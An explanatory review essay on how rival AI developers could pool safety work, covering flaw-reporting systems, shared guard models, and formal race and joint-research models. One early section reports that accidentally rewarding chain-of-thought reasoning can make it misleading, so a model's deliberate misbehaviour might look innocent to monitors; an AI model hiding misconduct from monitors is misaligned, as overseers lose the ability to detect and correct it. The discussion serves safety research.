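# Pooling resources among AI developers for safety: incentives to cooperate and the technical conditions for sharing

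## What developers could pool, and the two obstacles

A small number of companies, among them OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Meta, train the most capable artificial intelligence (AI) models and compete for customers, staff and investors. Each also works on safety by testing its models for dangerous behaviour, training them to refuse harmful requests and monitoring how people use them. Much of that work addresses problems the companies share, and since at least 2018 researchers have proposed that developers pool some of it. Pooling means putting a resource, such as test results, data or money, where several developers can use it for safety. The two obstacles are that a developer may lose by helping a rival, and that the help may be useless to the rival because their systems differ.

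A model is a very large mathematical function that turns an input, such as a question, into an output, such as an answer. Its parameters, also called weights, are the numbers that determine what it does, and a large model has billions of them. A training program adjusts them step by step, first until the model predicts ordinary text well, and then in further rounds that shape how it answers people. Developers use some of these later rounds for safety training. In one common method, reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), people compare answers and the program adjusts the parameters to make the kind they preferred more likely. Safety training changes the same parameters that store the model's knowledge of grammar and chemistry, so a developer has no separate safety file to send to a competitor. A guard model, which classifies the main model's inputs or outputs as allowed or not,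 is easier to share because it is a second model that a developer can build and test separately.

### One error at two companies

Many current models write out their reasoning before they answer. Developers read this "chain of thought" (CoT) for signs of misconduct, which works only if training has not rewarded the reasoning for looking good. According to *Anthropic repeatedly accidentally trained against the CoT, demonstrating inadequate processes*, a critique by the AI safety group Redwood Research, Anthropic accidentally gave such rewards more than once. Redwood Research explains that this can make the reasoning misleading, so developers may take deliberate misbehaviour for an innocent mistake. Later models could partly inherit the problem if their training starts from an affected model's reasoning.

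OpenAI found the same kind of error in the training of several of its models, including GPT-5.4 mini. It found no clear loss in how well people can monitor the models' reasoning, though it could not rule out effects that are harder to measure. In Redwood Research's *A review of "Investigating the consequences of accidentally grading CoT during RL"*, an outside reviewer estimated that the evidence removed about 80% of the extra worry the news alone would have caused.

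Suppose developer A finds an error in how it trains models, and developer B has probably made the same error. A could send B a page describing the error or the software that caught it. It could also give B's researchers access to an affected model so they can see the error's effects, or lend B an engineer for a week.

A has reasons not to do any of this. The admission would embarrass A and help B's sales staff argue against buying from A. A precise description also shows how A rewards its models during training, which is part of how A makes them capable. And B may not be able to use everything it gets. Almost anyone can use the page of description, but A's detection software will run at B only if B's training system keeps similar records in a similar form.

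In the real case both companies went public, and any third developer now has a reason to check its own code. But two disclosures are weak evidence that developers do this routinely, and the wider evidence is less encouraging. *FLARE-AI* (Longpre, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) compared 12 systems for reporting flaws in AI and consulted 49 experts from 32 organisations. It defines "flaw" broadly, as any conditions or behaviours that allow someone to violate a policy on safety, security or other undesirable effects. Eight of the 12 systems involve some coordination across organisations, but recipients do not pass reports on by default, and developers share little with each other even when a flaw plainly concerns several of them. A researcher who finds a way around the safeguards of many models must therefore report it to each company separately.

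Companies' promises to share information can be noncommittal. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025) gave one developer half marks for sharing information with industry peers and governments, because the developer's wording relied heavily on "may" and "aim to". The company "aims to" inform government authorities about a seriously risky model but only "may also consider" telling other outside organisations, so its promise is weakest where rivals would benefit.

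### What there is to share

Felstead (2025), in *Enabling Frontier Lab Collaboration to Mitigate AI Safety Risks*, writes that competing laboratories could test each other's models, disclose incidents and near-misses, exchange safety methods, share computing power, and jointly build models for use in safety evaluation. Developers could also pool data, parameters, finished safety components, money and staff.

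Sharing can cost the giver in two ways. Some resources get used up, as an hour on a computer chip does when someone else takes it. Others survive copying intact, and the giver loses only the advantage of being the sole owner. A further worry is that the shared item may teach the receiver how to build a more capable model. Reasoning from the nature of each resource gives roughly this picture:

| Resource | Cost to the giver | Does it show how to make models more capable? |
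|---|---|---|
| Information about flaws | Almost nothing to copy; some embarrassment, and a risk that attackers obtain it | Usually little, unless it describes training methods |
| Test access | Staff time and computing power; rivals see the weaknesses | Somewhat, since a tester can learn from the outputs |
| Data | Expensive to collect, cheap to copy; may contain private information | Lists of harmful requests hardly at all; examples of good answers more so |
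| Parameters | Nothing used up, but the receiver may get the product itself | Yes, most of all when the giver shares the whole model |
| Safety components, such as guard models | Loss of a selling point | Little, if the component works apart from the main model |
| Computing power | Used up | Not in itself, though the receiver may turn it to other work |
| Money | Used up | No |
| Staff | Unavailable while on loan, and may not come back | A great deal, since people carry know-how with them |

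Money is the simplest resource to pool. Members of the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body, already support independent safety research through a common fund. But pooling money also helps the least, because a well-funded developer may still lack a test or data set that a rival has built.

For most of the other items, what the giver loses depends on how much detail it includes. *The Malicious Use of Artificial Intelligence* (Brundage, Avin and colleagues, 2018) describes openness as a scale that runs from a vague description of an achievement, through an outline of the method, to source code with a trained model and tutorials. Each step lowers the skill someone else needs to reproduce the result. The more detail developer A shares with B, the more it helps B and the more it gives away. Access over a network is a compromise, since B can query A's model while A keeps the code and parameters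 to itself. Brundage and colleagues warn that even then an outsider may be able to reconstruct some of the underlying technology from the answers.

Safety knowledge and capability knowledge also overlap more than the table suggests. *In Which Areas of Technical AI Safety Could Geopolitical Rivals Cooperate?* (Bucknall, Siddiqui and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of RLHF, which makes models both safer and better performing. The paper is about rival states, chiefly the United States and China, but two of its concerns apply just as well to companies. Joint safety research might advance the capabilities of all AI systems, so that no participant keeps the gain to itself. Or it might help a lagging rival more than the leader, and a leader who expects that will not take part. The paper also raises the risk of exposing secrets unrelated to AI, which matters more to governments, and the risk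 that a partner plants a hidden weakness, known as a backdoor, in something built together, which would worry any company that runs a competitor's software.

Bucknall and colleagues assess four areas of cooperation against these risks. They find that written protocols for good practice and methods for verifying claims about AI systems are easier areas for cooperation than shared infrastructure and joint evaluation of models. Protocols carry less risk because they mostly record what all sides already know. But this also implies that the safest things to share will often be the ones the receiver needs least.

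One exception dates from the early 1960s, when the United States gave the Soviet Union basic designs for permissive action links, devices that prevent unauthorised nuclear detonation. Early versions were simple enough to explain without revealing sensitive information about the weapons, and both sides gained from fewer accidents. The AI equivalent would be a safety component that works well and reveals almost nothing about the model it protects. Whether such components exist is partly an engineering question.

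### Unwilling owners and incompatible systems

The willingness problem is whether each developer has reason to cooperate, given what the others may do. The technical conditions are the system properties that determine whether one developer's safety work can work in another's systems. Unwillingness and unmet technical conditions can each prevent pooling on their own.

Suppose two laboratories trust each other completely and agree to exchange all their safety work. The first has adjusted its model's parameters so that the model refuses to help with weapons. The second cannot apply that adjustment, however willing both are to share, because its model has a different number of layers and a different arrangement of parameters within them.

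Suppose two companies have built their products on the same openly published model. If one company made a safety adjustment, the other could use it in its own product with little work. The first company still doesn't share it, because customers pay more for the safer product or because its lawyers advise against dealing with a competitor.

Better contracts or legal assurances would do nothing for the two laboratories, and a common file format would do nothing for the two companies.

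Flaw reporting faces both obstacles, and the technical one is that reporting forms differ. Among the forms that Longpre and colleagues compared, one of OpenAI's has 7 fields and the one from MITRE ATLAS, a catalogue of attacks on AI systems, has 53. The forms sort harms into different categories and accept different kinds of problem. Most identify the system only by the model's name, though developers also need the version and how the person reached it (through a website, say, or another company's product). So writing a report for one developer does little to speed up writing one for another.

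Longpre and colleagues built a form that produces one machine-readable report and can send it to several developers and registries at once. *Red Teaming AI Red Teaming* (2025) similarly proposes that coordination centres route standard reports by subscription, so that Meta would receive every report tagged with its model Llama 3.3. Both designs address the format problem. They also avoid part of the willingness problem, because reports go directly to each developer and no developer has to decide whether to help a rival. This works only for flaws that outsiders find. The training error at Anthropic was in the company's own process, so no outside tester could have reported it.

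### Where the two questions entered the literature

Brundage and colleagues treated developers' willingness to share as a matter of trust. Their 2018 report on the misuse of AI by criminals and hostile states proposes research on "Sharing regimes that favor safety and security", modelled on the Information Sharing and Analysis Center, through which companies tell each other about cyberattacks. In an AI version, members would share hazardous findings only with organisations that meet set criteria, such as following good security practices or agreeing to random inspection by other members or an agreed third party. More people could then examine a danger without making public how to cause it.

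The proposal consists largely of open questions about what would make an organisation trustworthy enough, what kinds of information the group should exchange, and how groups could come to see the arrangement as good for all of them. It suggests a shared computing cluster for certain kinds of research as a possible incentive. It mostly leaves commercial rivalry aside, since it expressly excludes from its scope a "race to the bottom" on safety between competing groups. Askell, Brundage and Hadfield addressed that competition a year later.

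The 2018 report also raises the technical question of what would count as "patching" an AI system. In ordinary software, a vendor replaces the faulty lines and sends the same repair to every customer, but a fault spread across billions of parameters has no faulty line to replace.

*AI Research Considerations for Human Existential Safety (ARCHES)* (Critch and Krueger, 2020) states the technical obstacle as a general principle: the technical properties of AI systems can add to or reduce the options for collaboration in overseeing AI. Collaboration here means exchanging reliable information and commitments. In the paper's example, the Alpha Institute worries about the risks the Beta Institute might take with a new technology, so it offers Beta some direct control over Alpha's own use of the technology in return for similar control over Beta's. This bargain is possible only if someone has built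 a system that allows divided control. The simplest version runs only after several parties have entered their passwords. More complex versions use cryptography, or split a trained system into parts that different owners hold.

Critch and Krueger argue that developers who cannot share control of a powerful system each have a reason to race to build one first, and that being able to share control would ease this pressure somewhat. The two obstacles are therefore separate, but changing the technical conditions can change what developers are willing to do. The argument is conceptual, with no experiment to support it. Critch and Krueger also identify risks of sharing control. A partner might stop the shared system so often that it becomes useless, a failure in one institution might harm another, and companies that work closely together might collude against the public.

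### Pooling and slowing down

Sharing safety work and agreeing to build more slowly are different requests, though discussions of cooperation between AI developers often combine them. Felstead lists an agreed pause in development alongside joint testing and shared computing power. A developer that shares test results uses some staff time and perhaps gives up part of a lead, whereas one that pauses gives up sales and progress for as long as the pause lasts, and loses much more if a competitor quietly continues development.

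The law also treats agreements to pause development differently from joint safety research. Under the American competition law that Felstead analyses, courts usually condemn agreements between competitors to restrict output without weighing the benefits. A contract to pause development risks being condemned on that basis. Courts judge most other agreements case by case, weighing the gains for competition against the harm. They would normally assess joint safety research this way, but might not approve it. A company that pauses without an agreement runs little legal risk.

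Some plans involve both pooling information and restricting output. Under a scheme by Alaga and Schuett that Felstead discusses, a developer whose model fails a test for dangerous capabilities stops work on that model and similar ones. The other developers receive a warning and then stop comparable work too. A company could accept the warning system but refuse the halt, and its refusal would not indicate whether it is willing to share safety work.

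## Formal models of a race between developers

Researchers have studied developers' willingness to cooperate on safety mainly as a race. Several developers work towards a similar system, the first to finish earns the most, and each can go faster by doing less safety work. In the models below, a developer chooses how careful to be or how fast to go. None includes a decision to share a test or a guard model with a rival, so applying them to pooling requires an extra inference. That inference is often simple, because a developer that fears falling behind also has a reason to keep its safety work to itself.

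### Why the usual incentives may be too weak

Most companies make their products reasonably safe because unsafe ones lose customers, attract lawsuits or break regulations. In *The Role of Cooperation in Responsible AI Development* (2019), Askell, Brundage and Hadfield, who all worked at OpenAI at the time, argue that these three pressures may be weaker for AI.

Customers can punish a developer for an unsafe product only if they can recognise that it is unsafe, and hardly anyone outside the developer can judge how a complex model will fail. Waiting to see which products cause accidents is a poor plan when an accident might be irreversible. The developer may not know how its model will fail either, and a company that overestimates the safety of its system will spend too little on testing.

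Lawsuits work badly when the damage is too diffuse to blame on one company. If AI systems make people trust online information less, no particular person has a claim. A company also can't lose more than it owns, so it has little financial reason to distinguish between an accident that would bankrupt it and one ten times worse. Regulation could cover these cases, but regulators would have to understand the technology, companies can move abroad, and rules are often introduced late. Few rules dealt with AI specifically in 2019, so this part of the argument is the most out of date.

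Competition weakens these incentives further. If one developer cuts its testing to move faster, its rivals can expect to finish lower in the race, so they cut testing too. Each ends up in roughly the position it started in, but with more dangerous systems. Askell and colleagues ask why drug companies, which also gain from reaching the market early, don't all do this. Their most plausible answer is that regulation, liability and customers already penalize drug companies for safety failures. If so, racing to the bottom results from competition under weak institutions, and AI developers could escape it as other industries have.

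Askell and colleagues assume, as a worst case, that companies care only about profit. They don't believe this, and they warn that treating companies this way can make them care only about profit.

### When cooperation pays

To see what would make cooperation more likely, Askell and colleagues use a game with two players. A developer "cooperates" if it keeps up an acceptable level of safety investment and "defects" if it doesn't. One could equally take cooperating to mean sharing a safety tool with the other developer. Developer A's payoff depends on both choices:

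| | B cooperates | B defects |
|---|---|---|
| A cooperates | R | S |
| A defects | T | P |

Let p be the probability, in A's judgement, that B will cooperate. Then A expects pR + (1 − p)S from cooperating and pT + (1 − p)P from defecting. If R is larger than T, and P is larger than S, cooperating pays whenever

p > (P − S) / ((R − T) + (P − S)).

Suppose R = 10, T = 8, P = 4 and S = 1. The threshold is 3 / (2 + 3) = 0.6, so A should cooperate only if it thinks B is more than 60% likely to do the same. If some protection reduces A's loss when it cooperates and B does not, raising S from 1 to 3, the threshold falls to 1 / (2 + 1), or one third. A can then reasonably cooperate even with a partner it somewhat distrusts.

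Game theorists call this an assurance game, or stag hunt, in which each side prefers to cooperate if it is confident enough that the other will. If T rises to 11 and S returns to 1, the game becomes a prisoner's dilemma. A now does better by defecting whether B cooperates (11 against 10) or defects (4 against 1). No level of trust makes cooperation the better choice, although both would rather have 10 each than 4 each.

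The five factors that Askell and colleagues think favour cooperation correspond to the five quantities in the inequality. Cooperation becomes more attractive when:

- A trusts B more (higher p);
- mutual cooperation is worth more (higher R);
- A loses less if B lets it down (higher S);
- A gains less by letting B down (lower T);
- mutual defection is worse for both (lower P).

Trust and payoffs also affect each other. If B learns that A has more to gain from cooperating, B has more reason to expect A to cooperate and so is more likely to cooperate too, which in turn gives A more reason to trust B. Distrust can build up in the same way. Close competition makes cooperation harder because a small cut in safety can then change who is ahead, which raises T. Askell and colleagues cite OpenAI's 2018 promise to stop competing with, and start assisting, any safety-conscious project that came close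 to building highly general AI first. Such a promise, if credible, would give the leader less to fear from a close rival.

Askell and colleagues propose four strategies. One is to correct false beliefs, such as the belief that safety risks are negligible or that companies' interests conflict more than they do. Another is to work together on shared research problems, including data sets for safety research, common benchmarks and methods for proving how a system will behave. This second strategy is pooling in the sense used here. It could raise S, since a developer with good shared safety tools has less to lose by being careful, and it lets companies see who is working on what. Askell and colleagues also note a technical obstacle to pooling, which is that code and results can be hard to separate from a company's product plans and internal software.

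They also recommend letting outsiders see more of how developers work, in small reciprocal steps so that neither side ever reveals much more than the other. Finally, they suggest penalties and rewards, such as early access to new computer chips for companies that meet safety standards. Experience in other industries suggests that penalties matter. The American nuclear industry's self-regulation body has a better reputation than the chemical industry's, possibly because a government regulator monitors it and can impose sanctions.

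The two-player game leaves out that real companies can cooperate partially, may neglect safety without deciding to, and can disagree about whether someone has broken an agreement. It is also played only once, which understates the prospects for cooperation, since companies that interact repeatedly can reward and punish each other.

### Trading safety for speed

*Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) derives the payoffs from a model of the race, whereas the game takes them as given. In the model, n teams try to build the first powerful AI. Each team has a capability drawn at random between 0 and µ, and chooses a safety level s between 0 (no precautions) and 1 (complete safety). A team's score is its capability minus its safety level, and the highest score wins. The winner's AI works with probability s and causes a disaster with probability 1 − s.

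A team gets a payoff of 1 if its own AI succeeds and 0 if any team's AI causes a disaster. If a rival's AI succeeds, the team gets 1 − e, where e measures enmity. At e = 0 the team doesn't mind whose AI succeeds, and at e = 1 a rival's success is as bad as a disaster.

Suppose no team knows how capable anyone is, itself included. A team that lowers its safety by a tiny amount ε gains ε/µ in its chance of winning. Winning instead of losing is worth s × e to it, so the benefit is εse/µ. The cost is a slightly higher chance of disaster if it wins, which it does with probability 1/n, so the cost is ε/n. When the two are equal, no team gains by changing its safety level alone. This is a Nash equilibrium, and it gives

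s = µ/(en),

or complete safety if that number is above 1. Safety therefore falls as the number of teams or their enmity rises, and rises with µ, because cutting corners gains little when skill mostly decides the race.

Armstrong and colleagues work out two more cases, in which each team knows its own capability or knows everyone's. With µ = 2, their formulas give the following probabilities of disaster:

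| Teams | Enmity | Nobody knows any capability | Each knows its own | Everyone knows all |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 1 | 0% | 33% | 42% |
| 2 | 0.5 | 0% | 19% | 23% |
| 5 | 1 | 60% | 67% | 67% |
| 5 | 0.5 | 20% | 44% | 45% |

The direction of the effects is more interesting than the exact figures, which are not forecasts because nobody knows what µ or e would be for real companies. Halving enmity lowers the risk in every row that has any to begin with, and going from two teams to five raises it in every column. In other cases, such as when skill matters a great deal and each team knows only its own capability, extra teams can reduce the risk, because only weak teams take risks and a weak team is less likely to win against many others.

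In this model, knowing about rivals' progress increases the danger because a leader who sees a rival close behind cuts its safety margin to stay ahead. This appears to conflict with the advice of Askell and colleagues to be more open. Part of the conflict disappears because a company can show a rival how it tests its models without revealing how good its next model is. Armstrong and colleagues also concede that secrecy can hinder trust, which developers may need to reach any agreement.

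"Racing to the Precipice" suggests sharing technologies or discoveries to lower enmity, and merging teams to reduce the number of competitors. Its payoffs also show when a team would want to help a rival with safety, though the paper doesn't model such help. At enmity 1, a team gains nothing from making a rival's AI safer, because the rival's success is worth no more to it than a disaster. At enmity 0.5, the rival's success is worth half as much to the team as its own, so a free safety tool might be worth giving away. But the rival could use the tool to go faster at the same level of risk, and a team that expected this would be more reluctant to share it.

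### How strategies spread, and when rules help

Armstrong and colleagues assume that teams calculate their best choice, while Han, Pereira and colleagues (2019), in *To regulate or not*, assume that teams copy each other. They use evolutionary game theory, which models a population of players who occasionally compare their results with another player's and tend to adopt the more successful strategy. A few players also try something new at random. Over time, some strategies become common.

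In this model, a developer that follows safety rules moves at speed 1, while one that ignores them moves at a speed s greater than 1. Each developer earns a small payoff every round, and following the rules reduces its payoff. The first to finish wins a large prize, which is split if there is a tie. A developer that always ignores the rules loses everything with probability p_r.

When the finish is near and the prize dwarfs the earnings along the way, two formulas divide the possibilities. Developers as a group do better by being safe if p_r is above 1 − 1/s. But safe behaviour spreads by copying only if p_r is above 1 − 1/(3s). If ignoring safety makes a developer 1.5 times as fast, the boundaries are about 0.33 and 0.78:

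- Below a 33% risk, unsafe development spreads and also pays the group best.
- Between 33% and 78%, unsafe development spreads although everyone would be better off safe. Han and colleagues call this the dilemma zone.
- Above 78%, safe development spreads without any help.

The gap exists because two safe developers split the prize, whereas an unsafe developer competing with a safe one takes all of it, and sooner, unless disaster strikes. Roughly speaking, a strategy spreads if it would do better than the alternative against a rival equally likely to be safe or unsafe. In the earlier game, cooperation meets this condition when the threshold is below one half. With the first set of numbers, the threshold was 0.6, so defection would spread. Reducing the loss from betrayal lowered the threshold to one third, so cooperation would spread instead.

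Han and colleagues conclude that regulating unsafe behaviour helps in the dilemma zone, has no effect when risk is higher, and does harm when risk is lower. As the number of teams rises above two, the dilemma zone expands until it covers the safe zone, because a larger group is more likely to include at least one team willing to skip safety precautions. When the race is long, developers mostly act safely because steady earnings matter more than the prize. If risk is also low, then in the model it is better to encourage them to take more risks.

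That last recommendation depends heavily on the model's measure of welfare, which is the average payoff of the developers in the race. If an accident mainly hurts people outside the industry, risk-taking that benefits the developers could leave everyone else worse off. A regulator that read "innovation zone", the paper's name for the low-risk region, as a recommendation not to intervene would be ignoring the harm to third parties that worried Askell and colleagues.

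A regulator also can't easily tell which zone it is in, since the risks of a new technology are hard to measure before people use it widely. In *Voluntary safety commitments provide an escape from over-regulation in AI development*, Han, Lenaerts and colleagues (2021) look for a rule that works without this knowledge. In their model, two developers may promise each other before a race to act safely, and the promise holds only if both make it. Either the other developer or an outside institution punishes a developer that breaks the promise. A developer that makes no promise may take risks without penalty.

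Developers follow one of five strategies. Some promise to act safely and keep their word, either punishing cheats or not. Others promise and then cheat. The rest refuse to promise and act either safely or unsafely. Punishment slows a cheat down, from speed 1.5 to 0.5 in the main examples. A developer that does the punishing itself also slows down.

At low risk, developers that openly decline to promise safety become most common, so punishing only broken promises doesn't suppress risk-taking that benefits the group. Applying the same punishment to all unsafe behaviour, including by developers that made no promise, can suppress too much risk-taking at this level. In the lower part of the dilemma zone, the most common developers are those that promise safety, keep the promise and punish others that break theirs. They act safely only with partners that have also promised, so a developer that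 makes no promise cannot exploit them. At higher risk, developers act safely without any promise.

The result depends on punishment slowing the punisher only a little. When it slows the punisher as much as the cheat, some cheats survive. Han and colleagues suggest damage to public reputation as one penalty that would do little to slow the punisher. Members of a pool of safety resources have another, because they can stop sharing with a developer that breaks its word. That would hurt only a developer that had come to depend on the pool, which is one argument for putting something valuable in it.

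Other evolutionary models vary the participants. *Artificial Intelligence Development Races in Heterogeneous Settings* (2020) models races in which some participants have more influence than others. It suggests that intervening with a minority could change how the whole population behaves, which is encouraging for an industry with a few dominant companies. *Media and responsible AI governance* (2025) adds commentators who investigate developers and could give users some of the safety information they lack.

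### Racing and pacing when everyone shares the danger

Economists wrote the two most developed recent models while AI companies were publicly debating whether to slow down. In both models, a disaster caused by any one developer ruins every developer.

*Cooperating against Catastrophe* (Fudenberg and Koh, 2026) models two firms that can each change their speed of development at any moment, from a complete pause to a maximum speed. A safety threshold, which represents the state of safety research or society's preparedness, rises at a constant rate below that maximum. When the more advanced firm is above the threshold, both firms risk a disaster that ends their profits, and the risk can grow as that firm moves further above it. The race has no finish line. Each firm earns more as its own technology improves and less as its rival's does.

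If the danger is low, the firms race. At intermediate levels there are two stable outcomes: both firms race, or both hold back and develop no faster than safety work allows. If the danger is high enough, only holding back is stable. In that outcome, a firm that has fallen behind hurries to catch up, while the leader may pause until it does.

If the danger above the threshold is constant, two equal firms that start at the threshold do better by holding back when the yearly hazard exceeds (1 − g) times the yearly profit growth from racing together, where g is the speed of safety progress as a fraction of the firms' top speed. With 20% growth and safety moving at half of top speed, the hazard must exceed 10% a year. With safety moving at three quarters of top speed, it must exceed only 5%. These percentages are invented, but they illustrate how pooling can favor restraint. If shared research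 speeds up safety progress, firms give up less profit by holding back because they don't have to wait as long for safety to improve.

Pooling safety work can't guarantee restraint. Fudenberg and Koh find that racing can remain stable even when safety advances almost as fast as the firms can. Two firms may both race because each expects the other to, even though both are better protected than before.

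Fudenberg and Koh also find that hidden progress makes restraint harder, because a firm that can improve its technology in private before releasing it can build a larger lead before its rival responds. Secrecy is therefore dangerous in their model, unlike in Armstrong and colleagues' model, where teams choose a safety level once and knowing that a rival is close only pushes them to choose a lower one. Fudenberg and Koh's firms keep watching each other, so they can make restraint conditional on what they see. Their model is more realistic for frontier developers, which release new models every few months and do watch each other.

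*Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI* (Gan, 2026) estimates how much competition speeds up developers. It models the period between an AI that can automate machine-learning engineering and one that surpasses human scientists in every field. In the model, this period lasts 18 months when three developers race, and 69 months when a common rule limits all three in the way that best serves their joint interests. The probability of catastrophe is 75% with racing and about 4% with the rule.

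Developers race for two reasons. Each wants the prize for arriving early, and each bears only part of the danger it creates. Gan finds that removing the prize contest first closes more than 90% of the gap in catastrophe risk. Averaged over both orders of removal, the contest accounts for 65% of the gap, or 44% if the starting catastrophe risk is 25% instead of 75%. These figures are weak evidence of how strong either incentive really is. Gan took the 18 months and the 75% from a scenario by the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, and assumed that racing developers put half their computing power into making models more capable. Gan then set the pull of the prize at the level that made that choice rational.

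Under those assumptions, three results are relevant to cooperation. If one developer slows down alone, the others slow down only partly, and developers lose most of the benefit of a common rule. Requiring every developer to spend 25% of its computing power on safety instead of 5% would reduce the risk of catastrophe only from 75% to about 54%, so more safety work is a weak substitute for more time. If every developer published all its capability findings immediately, they would slow down to the pace of the common rule, because nobody could get ahead.

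The publication result suggests that sharing does not always speed up a race, though Gan acknowledges that it describes an ideal case. Real companies publish late, withhold some findings, and would also be helping foreign competitors. Sharing only safety findings would not have the same effect, because a developer could still win the prize with capabilities it kept secret.

Neither model gives developers full control over safety research. Fudenberg and Koh fix the speed of safety progress, and Gan fixes the share of computing power that goes to safety. *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* (2025), which models two equal players racing towards highly general AI, also limits the players' control over safety research and lists this among its limitations. The three models can therefore show the effects of faster safety progress, but not whether developers would choose to pool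 safety research.

### How much depends on the assumptions

Safety may not slow a developer down much, since some safety training, such as RLHF, also makes models perform better. Being first may not be worth much either, because a company that enters later can learn from the leader's mistakes. Askell and colleagues cite studies finding that latecomers often do better. They reply that their argument holds even if safety work contributes to speed, as long as spending the same money elsewhere contributes more.

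In the formulas of Han and colleagues, the dilemma zone remains even as the speed advantage of unsafe development shrinks towards nothing. Its boundaries move towards risks of 0% and 67%, because a developer with even a tiny lead wins the whole prize. Shared tools that make safe development faster would therefore help less than one might hope, if the race has a single winner.

The assumption that the race has a definite endpoint is the easiest to dispute. Several companies now sell comparable AI models, and none has won anything final. Askell and colleagues call a definite endpoint speculative and think developers may face an endless race to stay ahead. An endless race helps cooperation by giving companies more chances to reward and punish each other. But removing the endpoint doesn't remove the problem. In Fudenberg and Koh's model, firms still race when the danger is low, even with no prize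 at all. And if progress became fast enough for one company to gain a lead that no rival could close, the situation would again resemble a game played only once.

The models differ in whom a disaster harms. In Han and colleagues' basic version, it harms only the developer that took the risk. In the models of Armstrong, of Fudenberg and Koh, and of Gan, it harms every developer. Real accidents could do either, since a company whose chatbot gives dangerous advice may lose customers to its rivals, while a catastrophe could destroy the market for everyone. When Han and colleagues spread the harm across all the racers, their results for a short race stayed the same, but developers took more risks in a long race.

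A developer's incentive to pool safety resources depends partly on who would be harmed by a rival's accidents. If only developer B suffers from B's accidents, developer A has no selfish reason to make B safer, and may profit when B fails. If A would suffer too, helping B partly protects A. This suggests that developers will share most readily to prevent accidents that would damage them all, such as a catastrophe that brings down the whole industry, and least readily where safety helps sell their products.

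Harm to outsiders weakens all of these incentives, because developers count only their own losses. Fudenberg and Koh note that firms would find restraint easier if they also cared about losses to society. The models also assume that developers respond to the risks they do bear, which is uncertain. *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* (2026) found no support in its data for the predicted differences between risk levels.

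### Prisoner's dilemma or assurance game?

Assurance games and prisoner's dilemmas need different remedies. In an assurance game, good evidence that a rival will cooperate can be enough to make a developer cooperate too. Developers could provide that evidence by publishing their safety practices, letting auditors check them and starting with small exchanges. In a prisoner's dilemma, none of these measures works by itself, because a developer that is certain of its rival's cooperation still does better by defecting. Cooperation then requires changing the payoffs through penalties, payments or the prospect of losing future cooperation.

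Dasdan (2025) argues in *The Tragedy of Productivity* that AI development is a prisoner's dilemma with many players. Each developer gains by pressing ahead whatever the others do, but all would be better off if all held back. In theory, repeated interaction can sustain cooperation, but only if players are patient, expect to keep interacting and can see what the others do. Dasdan thinks AI development does not meet these conditions. The paper is preliminary and has a single author, and its empirical support is an analogy with the rapid escalation of drone warfare between Russia and Ukraine.

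By contrast, *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?* (2026) argues that self-interest could lead two states to stop developing AI that far exceeds human ability. Their choice depends on the gap between them, the size of the winner's advantage, the harm an uncontrolled system would cause and how uncertain the technology is. Askell and colleagues take a middle position. They define the problem by what developers expect of each other, so it can be either a prisoner's dilemma or an assurance game. They also note that a prisoner's dilemma played many times can come to resemble an assurance game.

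The disagreement is mostly about how large the danger is, as Han and colleagues' payoffs illustrate. In the short race, with unsafe developers 1.5 times as fast and the small earnings along the way ignored, two safe developers get half the prize each. At a 60% risk of disaster, an unsafe developer facing a safe one can expect 0.4 × 1.5 = 0.6 of a prize, allowing for its quicker finish. That is more than half, so the game is a prisoner's dilemma. At a 70% risk it can expect only 0.45, and the game becomes an assurance game in which cooperating is the better choice only if the rival is more than about 82% likely to cooperate. At a 90% risk, that threshold falls to about 18%. Fudenberg and Koh find a similar pattern with a different model, in which developers race when the danger is low and two outcomes are possible when it is moderate.

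Nobody has measured the danger well enough to say whether today's developers are in a prisoner's dilemma or an assurance game. Companies also disagree about the danger, so one may see a prisoner's dilemma where another sees an assurance game. Trusting the others to cooperate would not be enough to bring in a company that thinks the danger is small.

However, sharing safety work is usually a much smaller sacrifice for a developer than slowing down, so T probably exceeds R by less, if at all, when the choice is whether to share. Companies could face a prisoner's dilemma over speed but an assurance game over sharing test results or guard models. This argument weakens as the shared item reveals more about how to build a capable model, and it may fail altogether for a complete set of model parameters.

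## Formal models of joint safety research

The race models do not settle whether rivals would gain by producing safety knowledge together. Economists have long studied a similar question about research that makes a product cheaper to manufacture. The answer depends largely on how much of the research leaks to competitors anyway and on how the companies' efforts combine.

### Research that leaks to the rival

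d'Aspremont and Jacquemin (1988), in *Cooperative and Noncooperative R&D in Duopoly with Spillovers*, model two firms that sell the same product. Each first chooses an amount of research, x, which lowers its cost of making one unit. A share β of that research also reaches the rival without payment, so firm 1's unit cost is A − x₁ − βx₂. If β is near 0 the rival learns almost nothing, and if β is near 1 it benefits almost as much as the firm that paid. Doing x units of research costs γx²/2, so each extra unit costs more than the last. The firms then choose how much to produce, and the price is a − bQ, where Q is their total output.

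The firms compete over output throughout. For research, d'Aspremont and Jacquemin compare two arrangements: each firm maximises its own profit, or the two choose research levels that maximise their combined profit. Research per firm is then

separately: x = (a − A)(2 − β) / (4.5bγ − (2 − β)(1 + β))

jointly: x = (a − A)(1 + β) / (4.5bγ − (1 + β)²).

The joint figure is larger when 1 + β exceeds 2 − β, which means when β is above one half.

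The threshold is one half because firm 1's research affects firm 2 in two ways. Each unit lowers firm 2's costs by β, which helps firm 2, but it also lowers firm 1's costs by a full unit, so firm 1 sells more and firm 2 loses sales. In this market a firm's output responds twice as strongly to its own costs as to its rival's, so the two effects cancel at β = 0.5. Above that, firm 1's research benefits firm 2 on balance, and a firm that decides alone does too little. Below that, research is partly a way to take sales from the rival, and firms that decide together agree to do less.

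Suppose a = 160, A = 100, b = 1 and γ = 2. The formulas give these results for a high and a low spillover:

| | β = 0.8 | β = 0.2 |
|---|---|---|
| Research per firm, deciding separately | 10.5 | 15.8 |
| Research per firm, deciding jointly | 18.8 | 9.5 |
| Unit cost, deciding separately | 81 | 81 |
| Unit cost, deciding jointly | 66 | 89 |
| Profit per firm, deciding separately | 582 | 443 |
| Profit per firm, deciding jointly | 625 | 476 |

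Joint decisions increase the amount of research by almost 80% in the first case and reduce it by about 40% in the second, but profits rise in both. Two companies that want to plan their research together may therefore intend to do more of it or less.

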